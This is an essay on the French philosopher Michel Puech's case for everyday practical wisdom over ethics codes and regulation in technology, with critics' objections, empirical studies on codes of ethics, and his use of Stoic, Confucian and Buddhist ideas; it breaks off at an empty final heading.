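# Michel Puech's case for wisdom over rules in the ethics of technology

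## The 2008 book and the dispute over its retreat from politics

Michel Puech is a French philosopher of technology who taught at the Sorbonne in Paris. He argues that people live well with technology when they train their own judgement in daily life, and that codes of ethics and imposed restrictions do little to help them. According to *Michel Puech*, a short profile in Nonfiction, he is a classically trained philosopher who gradually turned to the critical analysis of modernity, especially technology. In his author's note for The Conversation, he mentions also teaching in engineering and business schools and consulting for companies. He had few colleagues in his field, and Guchet and Bensaude Vincent observe that philosophy of technology never became a legitimate branch of academic philosophy in France.

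Puech works in technoethics, the ethics of technology, which lies between the philosophy of technology and applied ethics. Philosophers of technology ask what tools and machines are and how they alter human life, while applied ethicists ask what people ought to do in a particular area, such as medicine or business. Technoethicists ask how people should design, use or refuse the devices around them.

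Law, rule-based ethics and virtue ethics can all offer guidance on technology, for example on phones and children. Legal regulation, such as a ban on phones in classrooms, binds people whether or not they agree and rests on penalties. Rule-based ethics derives duties from principles, for instance that nobody may exploit a child's weak self-control. A professional body can write those duties into a code for app designers, which may have no legal force. Virtue ethics judges conduct by the agent's character and practical wisdom, and treats rules and outcomes as secondary. A parent with practical wisdom notices that a child wants attention and puts the phone away. No rule could list all such moments in advance, and the parent learns to see them only by practice. Someone can favour virtue ethics and still want good laws, since a law can protect the conditions in which people form good habits.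 Puech relies almost entirely on practice, and most of the dispute over his work concerns how small a role he gives the law.

### The thesis of *Homo sapiens technologicus*

Puech set out his position in *Homo sapiens technologicus* (2008), whose subtitle pairs a philosophy of contemporary technology with a philosophy of contemporary wisdom. He starts from the coexistence of humans and artefacts. People make tools, and the tools shape the habits, skills and expectations of the people who live with them. Swierstra (2015), in *Does an Old Art Suffice for New Problems?*, finds the same idea in a later article by Puech and contrasts it with the views of older philosophers of technology, who mainly feared that objects would revolt and rule their makers. If each side shapes the other, it makes little sense to ask which is in charge. Technology has already shaped human nature, so there is no untouched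 version of it to defend against machines, and people cannot use tools without being changed by them.

Puech argues that industrial societies gained enormous technical power within a few generations, but their wisdom did not grow with it. In *Le développement durable*, a later book on sustainability, he explains this lag by comparing a horse with a steam engine. A living horse eats plants and fertilises them with its dung, so its energy runs in a cycle, whereas the engine's horsepower comes from burning a resource and giving nothing back. Puech thinks a lag in institutions, society and culture has hidden the depth of this change from the people living through it, who always had something more urgent to do than examine it.

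Puech doesn't think further invention will close the gap. He objects to waiting for technical progress to repair the damage, as when the builders of nuclear plants trusted their descendants to work out what to do with the waste. He cites a 1991 study by the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, for the claim that the technical means of an ecologically sound economy already existed. In his view, people lack the ability to live well with what they have, and nobody can acquire that ability for someone else. His remedy is therefore personal practice, using exercises borrowed from Stoic and Asian traditions. In his 2018 chapter *Wisdom in the technosphere*, he calls for new "software" in philosophy to deal with the technosphere, the whole technological environment in which people now live.

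### Politics as something people have stopped using

One section of the 2008 book is titled "Désuétude de la politique", the obsolescence of politics. The word "désuétude" can also describe a law that has not been repealed but is no longer applied. This suits Puech's attitude, since he expects little from governments but does not propose to abolish them.

His reasons are partly historical. In *Sustainability Means Ethics and This Is a Cultural Revolution*, Puech makes what he calls an a posteriori argument, one from experience, that institutions have taken up sustainability and failed. He describes a tide of expert reports and advice, often of high quality, and says that public authorities carry out a "symbolic" 1 percent of it. That number is rhetorical, and the record is more mixed than he allows. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out most of the chemicals that destroy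 the ozone layer. Changes in how individuals chose their refrigerators would not have done that in the same time.

Puech also distinguishes three kinds of change that might make society sustainable. Governments could adjust the present economy, mainly by making prices reflect ecological damage. People could change how they live, produce and consume. Or a political movement could replace the market economy and its form of democracy. Puech chooses the change in ways of living and regards the other two as obstacles to it. He thinks economic adjustment is a way to avoid deeper change, and that drivers, for example, should not wait for a 99.9 percent tax on petrol before they stop wasting it. He also thinks the advocates of institutional revolution use the wish for a sustainable life to serve their own political cause.

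Puech draws on the American tradition of civil disobedience to argue that such conduct has political force. Ralph Waldo Emerson had preached self-reliance in the 1840s. His friend Henry David Thoreau spent a night in jail in 1846 for refusing to pay tax to a state that tolerated slavery, and later argued that a government depends on the cooperation of the people it governs. Puech describes a power that individuals exercise from below by withdrawing their consent, alongside the more familiar kind that works down from the top of a hierarchy by repression. He adds that a person who changes also changes the surrounding world in ways that force cannot, and he notes that Gandhi took his principles from Thoreau.

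The examples only partly support Puech. Gandhi led a mass movement with a party behind it, and he broke laws in public so that the authorities would have to respond. Thoreau wrote and lectured about his refusal. *Le modèle américain de la désobéissance civile, de Thoreau à nos jours* describes the retreat to Walden Pond as a withdrawal from society, but it presents civil disobedience as offering a model of society as a conversation in which everyone has a voice. A micro-action, Puech's term for a small everyday choice with ethical weight, often has no audience. Someone can withdraw consent from car culture by leaving the car at home without any official noticing.

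Puech gives institutions a role, but a late one. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he understands development as the growth of people's real freedoms, and he grants that these freedoms need institutional support. In his scheme, individuals and small communities act first, form networks that strengthen one another, and then "recruit" institutions to extend what already works. He has difficulty explaining why this has not happened in many places. He blames ecological disasters from Brazil to Bangladesh on weak and corrupt states and on deeply unequal societies, then says that the whole situation rests on individual behaviour, not external causes. But his list of the things that prevent people from building a self includes propaganda, endemic corruption and the total neglect of education, most of which are failures of government. If bad institutions can stop people from becoming self-reliant,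 personal practice cannot always come first.

### Schelling and the sum of small acts

Someone who drives or buys less can fairly ask what difference it makes. Puech answers by drawing on the American economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978) examines how individual choices add up to patterns across a population.

The argument begins with one person, who acts for their own reasons and needs no instruction from above. This person knows that many strangers face the same choice and that some are choosing the same way. They act with the awareness that they belong to an implicit collective, a group without membership lists or leaders. Their acts accumulate and change the situation the next person faces. Puech illustrates this last step, without naming Schelling, by imagining a cyclist at a red light looking down on the driver of a large car. Once enough people cycle,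 the car no longer confers status, and the next commuter finds it easier to give one up. The single act was therefore not futile, although no one could have traced its effect.

Schelling's own results are less encouraging. His best-known model uses two kinds of coin on a chequerboard to represent two groups of residents. Residents move unless at least a little over a third of their neighbours belong to their own group. The board ends up heavily segregated, though no resident wanted that. The French sociologist Raymond Boudon drew on Schelling's book for this gap between what individuals intend and what they jointly produce. Since good micromotives do not guarantee good macrobehaviour, Puech needs some reason to think they will produce it in his cases.

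His reason seems to be that Puech's practitioners are aware of others and know that they are part of something larger, whereas the residents on the chequerboard look only at their neighbours. This awareness helps if people want to do what others do but are unsure whether others will join in. Even then, a small difference can change the outcome, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100 people. One person acts unprompted, the next acts once one other person has acted, the next once two have, and so on up to 99, so everybody ends up acting. But if the person who was waiting for one other waits for two instead, the first person acts and nobody follows. The two crowds have almost identical values and would be hard to distinguish in a survey.

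Another of Schelling's cases bears directly on rules. For years most professional ice hockey players went without helmets, although they knew the danger. A player who wore one lost some field of vision and some reputation for toughness as long as his rivals played bareheaded. Schelling quotes a player who thought it foolish to go without a helmet, did so because the others did, and said nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Each player's awareness of the others kept the bad habit going until a rule ended it. Schelling therefore helps Puech only in some cases. People can start alone, and a custom may grow, when an act is worth doing for its own sake, such as giving a friend one's full attention at dinner. But if the first to act are put at a disadvantage and gain nothing until the rest follow, Schelling's analysis supports the binding rule that Puech hoped to do without.

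### The symposium in *Philosophy & Technology*

The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published a symposium on the book, online in 2013 and in print in 2014, with comments from four critics and a reply from Puech. In *Experimentation in Technological Wisdom*, Goeminne (2013) recalls meeting Puech in 2008 at a workshop in Roskilde, Denmark. Goeminne had already read Bruno Latour, Gilbert Simondon and Bernard Stiegler but had never heard of Puech.

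In his subtitle, Goeminne asks whether the political can be "kept off the practice ground". In a 2011 article he had proposed a "politics of the imaginable" that makes everyday practices, and the things people use in them, a primary concern of sustainability. On that view, the practices Puech turns to for training are already political. Langdon Winner's *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), which Puech translated into French, gives grounds for this view. Winner, an American political theorist, describes the mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. The machine was economical only on large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. A shopper could buy and use tomatoes wisely and still have no influence on the decision to develop the harvester.

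Puech partly answers this in the sustainability book, where he says that real politics now takes place at the scale of micro-actions. He cites the environmental consultants Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger for the view that work on the self need not mean rejecting politics and can be the basis for renewing it. Puech thus concedes Goeminne's point that practice is political, but he leaves open who decides about the harvester. Swierstra later objected similarly that large problems need large solutions.

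Tamar Sharon and Yoni Van Den Eede also took part. The title of Sharon (2013), *A return to wisdom via our technological relation to the world*, identifies what separates Puech from nostalgic critics of technology. He thinks people can return to wisdom through their use of devices rather than by turning away from them.

The sharpest attack came from the fourth critic, probably Bregham Dalgliesh, since the contribution refers readers to his work on the French philosopher Michel Foucault for a fuller argument. This critic sees in *Homo sapiens technologicus* the autonomous subject of liberal theory, who forms himself by his own reflection. The masculine pronoun is deliberate, because the book does not mention gender. The critic also finds Puech too detached, because most people are entangled with their devices here and now, and for them reflection and ethical action are heavy burdens. The critic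 also complains that Puech likes to make a point by reversing the order of a phrase, and that the reversal sometimes takes the place of an argument.

The disagreement over Foucault is substantive. Puech draws on Foucault's studies of techniques of the self, the exercises by which Greeks and Romans worked on their own conduct. The critic replies that Foucault always placed the person who performs these exercises inside relations of power and struggle, and that Puech keeps the exercises without the struggle. Other readers of Foucault support the critic's premise. *Performing askēsis with technology*, a study of healthcare innovations, separates Foucault's idea of freedom from the liberal one, in which individuals have a space free of any effects of power. Dalgliesh, in *Critique as Critical History*, attributes to Foucault an "agonistic" concept of freedom, in which freedom exists in contest.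 Puech may borrow a technique without the theory around it, but he then needs his own account of what power does to the person who practises it. Withdrawal of consent covers only the cases in which that person is free to withdraw.

The critic's last charge is political. American self-reliance made sense where state structures did not yet exist, the critic argues, but today it becomes the radical individualism of neoliberal politics and of Margaret Thatcher's claim that there is no such thing as society. Hamann (2009), in *Neoliberalism, Governmentality, and Ethics*, describes the neoliberal subject as an "atom" of self-interest, morally responsible for finding a way through social life by rational choice and calculation of costs and benefits. Puech's practitioner differs from this subject, because Puech wants ecological balance and human values to count for more than financial flows. The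 critic concedes a further difference, which is that Puech resembles the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom people form an authentic identity only against a shared moral background. In Puech, life with artefacts supplies that background. But Puech, like neoliberalism, places responsibility on the individual, including the individual with little money or time. To press this point, the critic adapts an old defence of formal rights, that a person who cannot afford to dine at the Peninsula Hotel is still formally free to do so.

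Puech's reply addresses some of these criticisms. He explains that he used masculine pronouns because defaulting to feminine ones would have struck French readers in 2008 as strongly ideological and worked against him. On access to technology, he cites international figures on ownership of computers and internet devices, and notes that Africa lagged behind but that mobile and shared access there seemed to be growing fast. He also cites research on innovation by users, including the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's notion of "generativity", the capacity of an open technology such as the personal computer to let people make things its designers never foresaw. These are fair points against the picture of consumers as helpless, but they are weaker against the objection about burdens, since a person can own a phone and still lack the schooling or free time that self-training takes. Generativity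 also depends on how manufacturers build their devices, and being wise does not let users build on a system that its maker has closed.

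## Why Puech thinks ethics codes fail, and what he puts in their place

Puech expects as little from the ethics documents that companies, universities and professional bodies issue as he does from governments. He makes the case against them in *Ordinary Technoethics* (2013), published in the *International Journal of Technoethics*. He seems to have written the article in 2012, since he gives that as the current year when he discusses Facebook.

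The title alludes to a quarrel in English-speaking philosophy. In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers close to logical empiricism hoped to construct science as a perfect language. Others, inspired by the later Wittgenstein and led by J. L. Austin at Oxford, studied how people actually talk, for instance how they make excuses. Puech applies this contrast to ethics. What he calls ideal technoethics derives norms for technology from general principles and hands them down as codes and recommendations. His alternative, ordinary technoethics, starts from how people use everyday devices and treats values as practices. But he thinks the masters of Austin's school kept refining their questions out of a kind of snobbery and never reached a practical conclusion.

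### From general principles to a chart on the wall

His argument has six steps:

1. Philosophers teach ethics as a pyramid with three levels. Metaethicists ask how ethics is possible at all. Normative ethicists formulate general rules, duties and values. Applied ethicists then work out norms for particular fields, such as medicine, engineering or parenting.
2. "Applied" here means derived from principles. An applied ethicist takes a description of the field, combines it with ready-made principles and reads off the norms. Whether real people act on them is somebody else's business.
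3. Companies and public bodies have adopted this method. They employ ethics specialists who turn out charts, advice and recommendations in a jargon that Puech compares to Orwell's newspeak.
4. Employees read these documents or pretend to, pin the chart to the wall and sigh. Usually nothing else happens.
5. The reason is that people do not act well by deducing conclusions from principles. They respond to the situation in front of them, using skills they already have.
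6. Anyone who wants the ethics of technology to change conduct should therefore start with those skills, and with the people who use the devices.

Consent notices on websites fit this description well. The principle of respect for autonomy leads to a duty to obtain informed consent. Lawyers turn that duty into a notice, which visitors click away without reading.

Puech claims that ethics codes have no specific effects in practice, but he mentions one exception in passing. In very unlucky cases, and perhaps only in the United States, an ethics chart that staff had to sign or accept with a mouse click can get somebody fired or change the outcome of a lawsuit. This exception suggests that a code does have effects once somebody with power enforces it.

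### Ethics as a skill

Puech relies on the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, author of *Ethical Know-How* (1999), for the idea that ethics is a skill. Varela held that ethical action consists of coping immediately with whatever confronts us, without first reaching a judgement by analysis. For example, a man who sees a stranger stumble on the stairs usually catches her arm before he thinks about his duties to strangers. In Varela's account, people acquire this behaviour like any other, by growing up in a society, until it becomes "transparent", meaning that they no longer notice themselves doing it. Puech adds that people now grow up among phones, computers, cars and microwave ovens, so many of their transparent skills involve machines.

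He compares these skills to a mother tongue. Children learn their first language by living among people who speak it and by trial and error, without studying its grammar. Most never become orators or poets, but they speak well enough. Pupils who use a language only at school seldom speak it that well, and Puech thinks academic ethics is like a dead language learned this way. He also borrows the phrase "digital natives", which the education writer Marc Prensky coined in 2001 for the generation born with computers, and asks whether there could be "ethical natives", ordinary people who act decently without applying a theory.

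Puech supports this with a distinction between two Greek words, *ethos*, with a short first vowel, which means custom or habit, and *êthos*, with a long one, which means moral character. He derives "ethics" from the first because he wants it to refer to what people actually do, as "ethology" refers to what animals do. Character is only a disposition, which someone can have without acting on it. This sets him slightly apart from most virtue ethicists, who emphasise character, though Aristotle himself connected the two words and taught that character grows out of habit. By treating values as practices, Puech commits himself to the view that only a change in what people do can show that their ethics has improved.

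Varela's account suits moments that leave no time to think, but many of the decisions that professional codes address are slower. A team deciding how much data an app should collect may discuss it for weeks and can consult a principle. Puech's argument that ethical action does not start in deliberation is much weaker for such decisions.

### Writing an email and declining Facebook

Puech's first extended example is writing an email. The writer has to decide whether an email suits the occasion better than a phone call, text message, letter or online chat. The writer then makes smaller decisions, such as when to send it, which of the recipient's addresses to use, how long to make it and how to sign it. A manager who has to tell an employee that a project has ended may realize that a message late on a Friday would spoil the employee's weekend, and wait until they can talk. Puech says such choices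 involve ethical assessments, that people get better at them through constant use, and that as far as he knows none of this skill comes from school or moral lectures.

Most of that is plausible, but written rules did play some part. In 1995 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, warned users in its "netiquette" guidelines against typing in capitals, because it looks like shouting. Nearly everyone now knows this, though few have read the guidelines, so a rule that started on paper can become a transparent skill.

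Puech's Facebook example begins with an invitation to join, through a link or from an acquaintance. He says little about privacy because he thinks it is common sense that users open their private lives to an advertising business as well as to their friends. He worries more about the time the site consumes and, drawing on danah boyd's 2008 dissertation on American teenagers and social networks, about the obsession with status, which users measure by counting "friends". He also objects that a private company has fenced off the centre of what ought to be a digital commons. For Puech, the right micro-action is an omission, "just don't connect, ever", and he wants neither a crusade against Facebook nor proof that it is evil.

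Puech's advice about Facebook is hard to reconcile with ethics as a sensitivity to context. "Never connect" is a rule without exceptions, even for a migrant whose family uses nothing else. Puech also supports it by saying that Facebook violates basic internet values, which he finds in well-known online declarations, and a declaration of values is much like an ethics chart. He could reply that a person who adopts a rule for herself differs from an employee who has to sign one. That distinction is fair, but it means he objects to imposing rules, not to having them.

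Puech ends the article by calling for four shifts. He wants people to move from the scholastic to the pragmatic, judging ethics by its use, and from the political to the ethical, in keeping with his view that politics has fallen into disuse. He also wants them to move from delegation to reappropriation, taking back the skills, time and responsibility they have handed to devices, experts or institutions. Finally, he wants them to exchange avidity for frugality, a value he takes from older traditions of wisdom. He expects users to bring about the change, and says that world summits and "imposed restrictions" will not. The last phrase makes his criticism much broader, because it covers laws as well as charts.

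### What happens when people see a code

Puech bases his claim that codes fail on his own experience in universities and corporate consulting. He names no firm and doesn't compare workplaces with and without a code. A consultant can see employees sigh at a new code, but he is unlikely to hear about it if one of them later turns down a bribe because of that code.

Puech's exchange with the British philosopher Nicholas Maxwell gives his view some support. In *What's Wrong With Science?*, Maxwell blames many of the failings of science on "standard empiricism", a doctrine that excludes ideas from science if nobody can test them empirically. Puech suggested in a review of the book that scientists often escape the damage by ignoring the philosophy of science. Maxwell objected, in *Débat N. Maxwell*, that the doctrine is part of the institutional structure of science and shapes research whether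 or not scientists reflect on it. Puech accepted in the same debate that scientists' conception of science influences their work, but he insisted on the difference between what people do and what they believe or say they do. This distinction helps him argue against a company that offers a signed code as proof of good conduct. But Maxwell's objection weakens Puech's case against codes, since institutions that can build a bad doctrine into daily work can presumably do the same with a good rule.

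The gap between doing and saying also limits what most research on ethics teaching in computing can show. At Northeastern University, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* that short ethics modules improved students' moral attitudes and made them feel better prepared. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), students who had completed an ethics course scored higher on measures of personal effectiveness and system responsiveness. Neither result shows how students act. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computing students look for jobs, acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether students will use what they learned.

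McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, came closer to testing Puech's claim. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code since 1972 and revised it in 2018. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and had them read a short version with the option to open the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 short dilemmas, many of them based on questions programmers had posted online, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure".

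The code made no statistically significant difference to how students or professionals responded to any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 were willing to write test-evading software, as were 21 of the 56 who did not.

This is good but limited evidence for Puech. McNamara and colleagues measured only intentions, and with about 50 professionals in each group they would probably have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The comparison group also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment shows only that the code added nothing detectable to a general reminder. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them would have written the software. This hints, in Puech's favour,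 that a concrete story may work where a principle does not, although students who remember such stories may have cared more to begin with. The case itself supports him less, because Volkswagen engineers objected to management, which shows they had perceived the problem, but did not take it to the authorities.

Other research suggests that codes can help. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no effect. Four years before Puech's article appeared, Schell-Busey's meta-analysis, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), found that codes, enforcement and support from top management had a positive and significant effect on decisions and behaviour. She recommended that regulators rely mainly on persuasion and keep sanctions in reserve.

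Even signing a commitment can change how people behave. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty* (2025) reports an experiment in which 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played an online game for money and could evade tax. Of the 21 versions of an honesty oath tested, ten raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Taking an oath just before a decision is different from accepting a company code on the first day of a job, but the result makes it harder to dismiss signed commitments in general.

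Academic ethics, taught through arguments from principles, can also change what people eat, which Puech himself treats as a field of micro-actions. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) had 730 philosophy students read an argument for vegetarianism and discuss it for 50 minutes. Half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Campus food receipts for 113 of the students showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 30 to 23 percent, while it stayed constant among 226 students who had not had the lesson. The change may not last, since in a similar experiment at Occidental College, where students learned about climate and health, meat purchases had returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year.

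Schwitzgebel and colleagues also review earlier work that favours Puech's view. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professional ethicists with other professors on matters such as giving to charity, littering and answering students' emails, and found that the ethicists behaved no better. We would expect this result if arguing from principles and acting well are different skills.

### Charts and enforced rules

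Even if corporate charts fail, enforceable rules may not, because a law usually has inspectors and penalties, which a chart on the wall lacks. Koetz and Hudson (2025), in *The Influence of Formal and Informal Ethical Systems on Employees' Unethical Decisions*, separated the code from its enforcement in an experiment with 374 American managers. Each read about Alex, a new manager choosing a supplier, who receives an expensive phone as a gift from one of the candidates. Some read a code that clearly required employees to return gifts, and others read a vague one. In the scenario, the company threatened offenders either with dismissal and possible prosecution or with a verbal warning and some training, and Alex's colleagues either returned all such gifts or kept them. The managers then rated how likely Alex was to keep the phone, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

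| Code and sanction | Colleagues return gifts | Colleagues keep gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Vague code, weak sanction | 2.22 | 5.18 |
| Vague code, strong sanction | 1.75 | 5.59 |
| Clear code, weak sanction | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Clear code, strong sanction | 1.93 | 4.27 |

Colleagues' behaviour mattered most. When colleagues returned gifts, the rules made hardly any difference. When they kept them, a clear code with a weak sanction did about as badly as a vague one, which matches Puech's account of the chart on the wall. In a preliminary study, one participant who read about a company of this kind suspected that the gift policy existed only to cover up the company's actual culture. But a clear code with a strong sanction lowered the rating noticeably. A strong sanction with a vague code made matters worse, apparently because people concluded that the company did not mean what it said. The ratings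 are predictions about an imaginary person and a single kind of offence, so they may exaggerate or understate what happens in a real office.

The importance of colleagues supports Puech's idea that people pick up their ethics from those around them, but it also shows a weakness in the comparison with a mother tongue. New employees in a corrupt office learn corruption as readily as children learn whatever language they hear. Puech says that ordinary ethical skills develop in a "benevolent environment", but he does not explain what people should do without one, which is the situation where the enforced rule helped in the experiment.

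Evidence on real misconduct comes from American investment advisers, whose qualifying exam changed in 2010 to cover less on rules and ethics and more technical material. Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more rules and ethics were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. They were also more likely to leave firms that had scandals, and their departures predicted further scandals. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority administers the exam and can punish these advisers, so the finding does not show that an unenforced chart would work. But Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam affected the advisers' sense of acceptable conduct as well as their knowledge of particular rules. Studying rules seems to have given them some of the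 perception that Puech expects to come only from practice.

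## The wisdom traditions Puech borrows and how he changes them

If acting well is a skill, adults who did not pick it up from the people around them need some way to train it. Puech looks for one in older traditions of wisdom. His 2010 paper *The four cultures* is about hybridising science with the humanities and East with West. In *Ordinary Technoethics*, he explains that he mixes sources because he wants concepts so robust that science and technological power cannot suffocate them. He took the project further in *The Ethics of Ordinary Technology* (2016), which combines European humanism and English-language pragmatism with Asian thought.

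### From the sage to the ordinary practitioner

Puech's main change is to make wisdom attainable for ordinary people. The Stoics' model of wisdom was the sage, who never errs. Seneca, the Roman Stoic, thought such a person might appear only once in five hundred years, like the phoenix. Strict Stoics considered everyone else a fool, and all fools equally far from virtue, just as a swimmer an arm's length below the surface drowns as surely as one on the seabed. Puech rejects this "heroic wisdom" in favor of ordinary wisdom, a practical wisdom that anyone can train in daily life.

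Puech finds a humbler Stoic model in Seneca's *proficiens*, the person making progress, whom he calls a "progressor and not professor in wisdom". Seneca counted himself among the imperfect and sorted people making progress into three classes, according to how many vices they had left behind and how likely they were to relapse. Puech keeps the idea of progress but drops the sage, whom the Stoics needed as the standard for measuring it. In *Wisdom in the technosphere*, his chapter in Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent's *French Philosophy of Technology* (2018), he proposes measuring progress by the coherence between people's behavior and the values they endorse. A miser who endorses hoarding money would pass that test, so Puech also has to rely on virtues such as benevolence and humility to define progress.

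Puech makes a similar change to the *junzi* of Confucianism. Citing the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, he reads the *junzi* as an "ordinary performer of ethics" and says everyone can be one. The word first meant a ruler's son, but Confucius used it for people of good character, whatever their birth. In the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, he has no hope of meeting a sage but would be content to meet a *junzi*. Both points support Puech's reading. But Confucius also says he has not yet managed to live as a *junzi* himself, and he compares the virtue of the *junzi* to wind and that of lesser people to grass, which bends when the wind blows. Translators often write "exemplary person" for this reason.

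Puech thus turns a leader whom others imitate into somebody who simply acts decently. Anyone can follow this model, but it leaves out the leader's influence on others, which his own theory needs. If people learn their ethics from those around them, as the experiment on gifts from suppliers also suggested, a corrupt office needs somebody whose conduct the others will copy.

### Training in the middle of other activities

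The Greek word *askesis* meant training, first of athletes and later of the soul. Puech uses it for a daily "ethical gymnastics" and compares the result to the trained reflexes of self-defence. He relies here on Foucault and on Pierre Hadot, a French historian who interpreted ancient philosophy as a set of spiritual exercises. Seneca, for example, examined each night what he had done and said that day.

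Puech describes reclaiming one's own time as Seneca's first lesson, and it opens the first of Seneca's letters to his friend Lucilius. Seneca writes that other people take some of our time by force and steal some, that some slips away, and that the most shameful loss is the one we suffer through carelessness. He adds that people let others bill them for the cheapest things, yet nobody who has taken up another person's time feels in debt. Puech applies the lesson to Facebook but leaves out Seneca's main reason for counting the hours, that we die a little every day. He also leaves out the Stoic belief in a rational providence whose decisions a wise person accepts.

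Puech takes from Zen Buddhism the idea of paying attention to ordinary things, especially through *samu*, the practice of meditating while doing chores. Musō Soseki, a fourteenth-century Japanese Zen master, taught that people should work and meditate at the same time. A monk can do this while sweeping the courtyard, and Puech thinks people can also do it while driving, shopping or even chatting in an online forum. In a chapter for Wiltse's *Relating to Things* (2020), he adds the Confucian practice of *gewu*, "reaching things", which means giving one's whole attention to the coherence of whatever one encounters. He hopes such attention will lead to "detached-attachments", in which someone who is fond of a phone, for example, notices the fondness and then decides whether to endorse it.

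Puech takes the ideas of non-action and humility from Peter Hershock, an American philosopher who applies Buddhist thought to technology. Hershock argues that the better people become at controlling their circumstances, the more their circumstances require control. An employee who can read work email in bed has one more thing to manage at night. A person who practices non-action breaks this cycle by leaving the next act of control undone. Puech also takes from Hershock the Japanese distinction between *jiriki*, self-power, and *tariki*, the power of another. He prefers self-power and warns that devices act as both "helpful others" and "magical formulas".

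This preference puts Puech on one side of an old Buddhist dispute. Teachers of Pure Land Buddhism, one of the largest traditions in Japan, defended other-power, or reliance on the Buddha Amida, because ordinary people could not keep up the training of monks. Their argument resembles the objection that Puech's exercises demand too much of people who have little time or schooling. Puech's goal of building a stronger self also fits poorly with the Buddha's teaching that no permanent self exists. Puech softens the conflict by adopting Hershock's view that a person consists of relations with others, but this view is hard to reconcile with the self-reliance he takes from Emerson.

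### Rules inside the traditions

The older traditions also contain many more rules than Puech's version of them. Confucius told his favourite student, who had asked about humaneness, to master himself and return to ritual. When the student asked for details, Confucius told him not to look at, listen to, say or do anything contrary to ritual. A whole book of the *Analects* describes small acts of this kind, such as Confucius not talking at meals and refusing to sit on a crooked mat. These acts resemble Puech's micro-actions, except that ritual prescribed many of them.

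Confucius did not follow ritual mechanically. Ritual called for a ceremonial cap of linen, but when people began to wear silk he did too, because silk was more economical. Ritual also required people to bow before climbing the steps to the hall. When others started bowing at the top, he thought it arrogant and kept to the old rule. He needed judgement to tell the two cases apart, but he applied it to rules he already knew. Puech can find some support in another passage, where Confucius warns that people governed by regulations and punishments will evade them and feel no shame. But the alternative Confucius offers is government by virtue and ritual.

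Buddhists also have rules. Lay followers undertake five precepts, against killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and intoxicants. They take these precepts on voluntarily, as rules of training, which makes them more like Puech's rule about Facebook than like a code that employees must sign. Monks in most traditions observe more than two hundred rules, and the monk who sweeps the courtyard as *samu* lives by a timetable and a monastic code. Dōgen, who founded the Sōtō school of Zen in Japan in the thirteenth century, wrote instructions for the monastery cook that cover washing the rice and putting away the utensils.

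Seneca directly addresses Puech's question in his ninety-fourth letter, where he answers Aristo of Chios, an earlier Stoic who thought it useless to give people precepts for particular situations. Seneca replies that even when a precept teaches us nothing new, it rouses our attention and helps us remember what we know. He adds that laws also help form good character, especially if they teach as well as command. In the next letter he argues that precepts need general principles, as leaves need a branch. This view is close to the pyramid of principles and applications that Puech wants to abandon.

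In all three traditions, people learned rules on the way to a skill that might later make the rules unnecessary. Confucius said that only at seventy could he follow his heart's desire without overstepping the line. Puech adopts this fluency but says little about the decades that led to it. *Wisdom in the Virtual Age* more broadly criticises followers of "world philosophy" for borrowing Stoic, Christian or Buddhist models indiscriminately. Puech borrows more carefully, but he tends to choose the parts that suit an individual practising alone.

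### Devices, homemade skills and what people care about

Puech changes his modern sources mainly by making them more favorable to technology. Albert Borgmann, a German-born American philosopher, contrasted a wood stove with central heating. Tending the stove takes skill, and a family gathers around it, while central heating supplies warmth without anyone's effort. Borgmann called activities like tending the stove or cooking a proper dinner "focal" because other activities and relationships form around them. Puech agrees that cooking dinner matters in this way, but he drops Borgmann's firm line between focal things and devices such as central heating. In the 2016 book, he also finds moral significance in the fluid interface of a smartphone and the familiar noise of an old vacuum cleaner. Borgmann nevertheless praised the book for giving the philosophy of technology new life.

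Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and critic of industrial institutions, revived the Latin word "vernacular" for what people make or do at home and neither buy nor sell, such as speaking a mother tongue or caring for children. Puech extends the word to skills with ordinary artefacts, including writing emails. He thinks such skills need not be nostalgic ones like chopping wood. The word fits the skill of writing emails, which nobody sells, but it fits the email service less well because the service's owner can change the terms.

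The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), separated the question of what to care about from ethics, which he took to concern our relations with other people. Somebody might reasonably care most about music, for example. Puech treats the two questions as one. He advises people to ask what is really important, rather than urgent or fashionable, and then to look after it directly instead of professing principles. He draws on Frankfurt to explain that people let devices decide for them because they have often never settled what matters. But a person can care deeply about something harmful, so the moral answer to Frankfurt's question has to come from elsewhere.

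### Having enough, and choosing a phone

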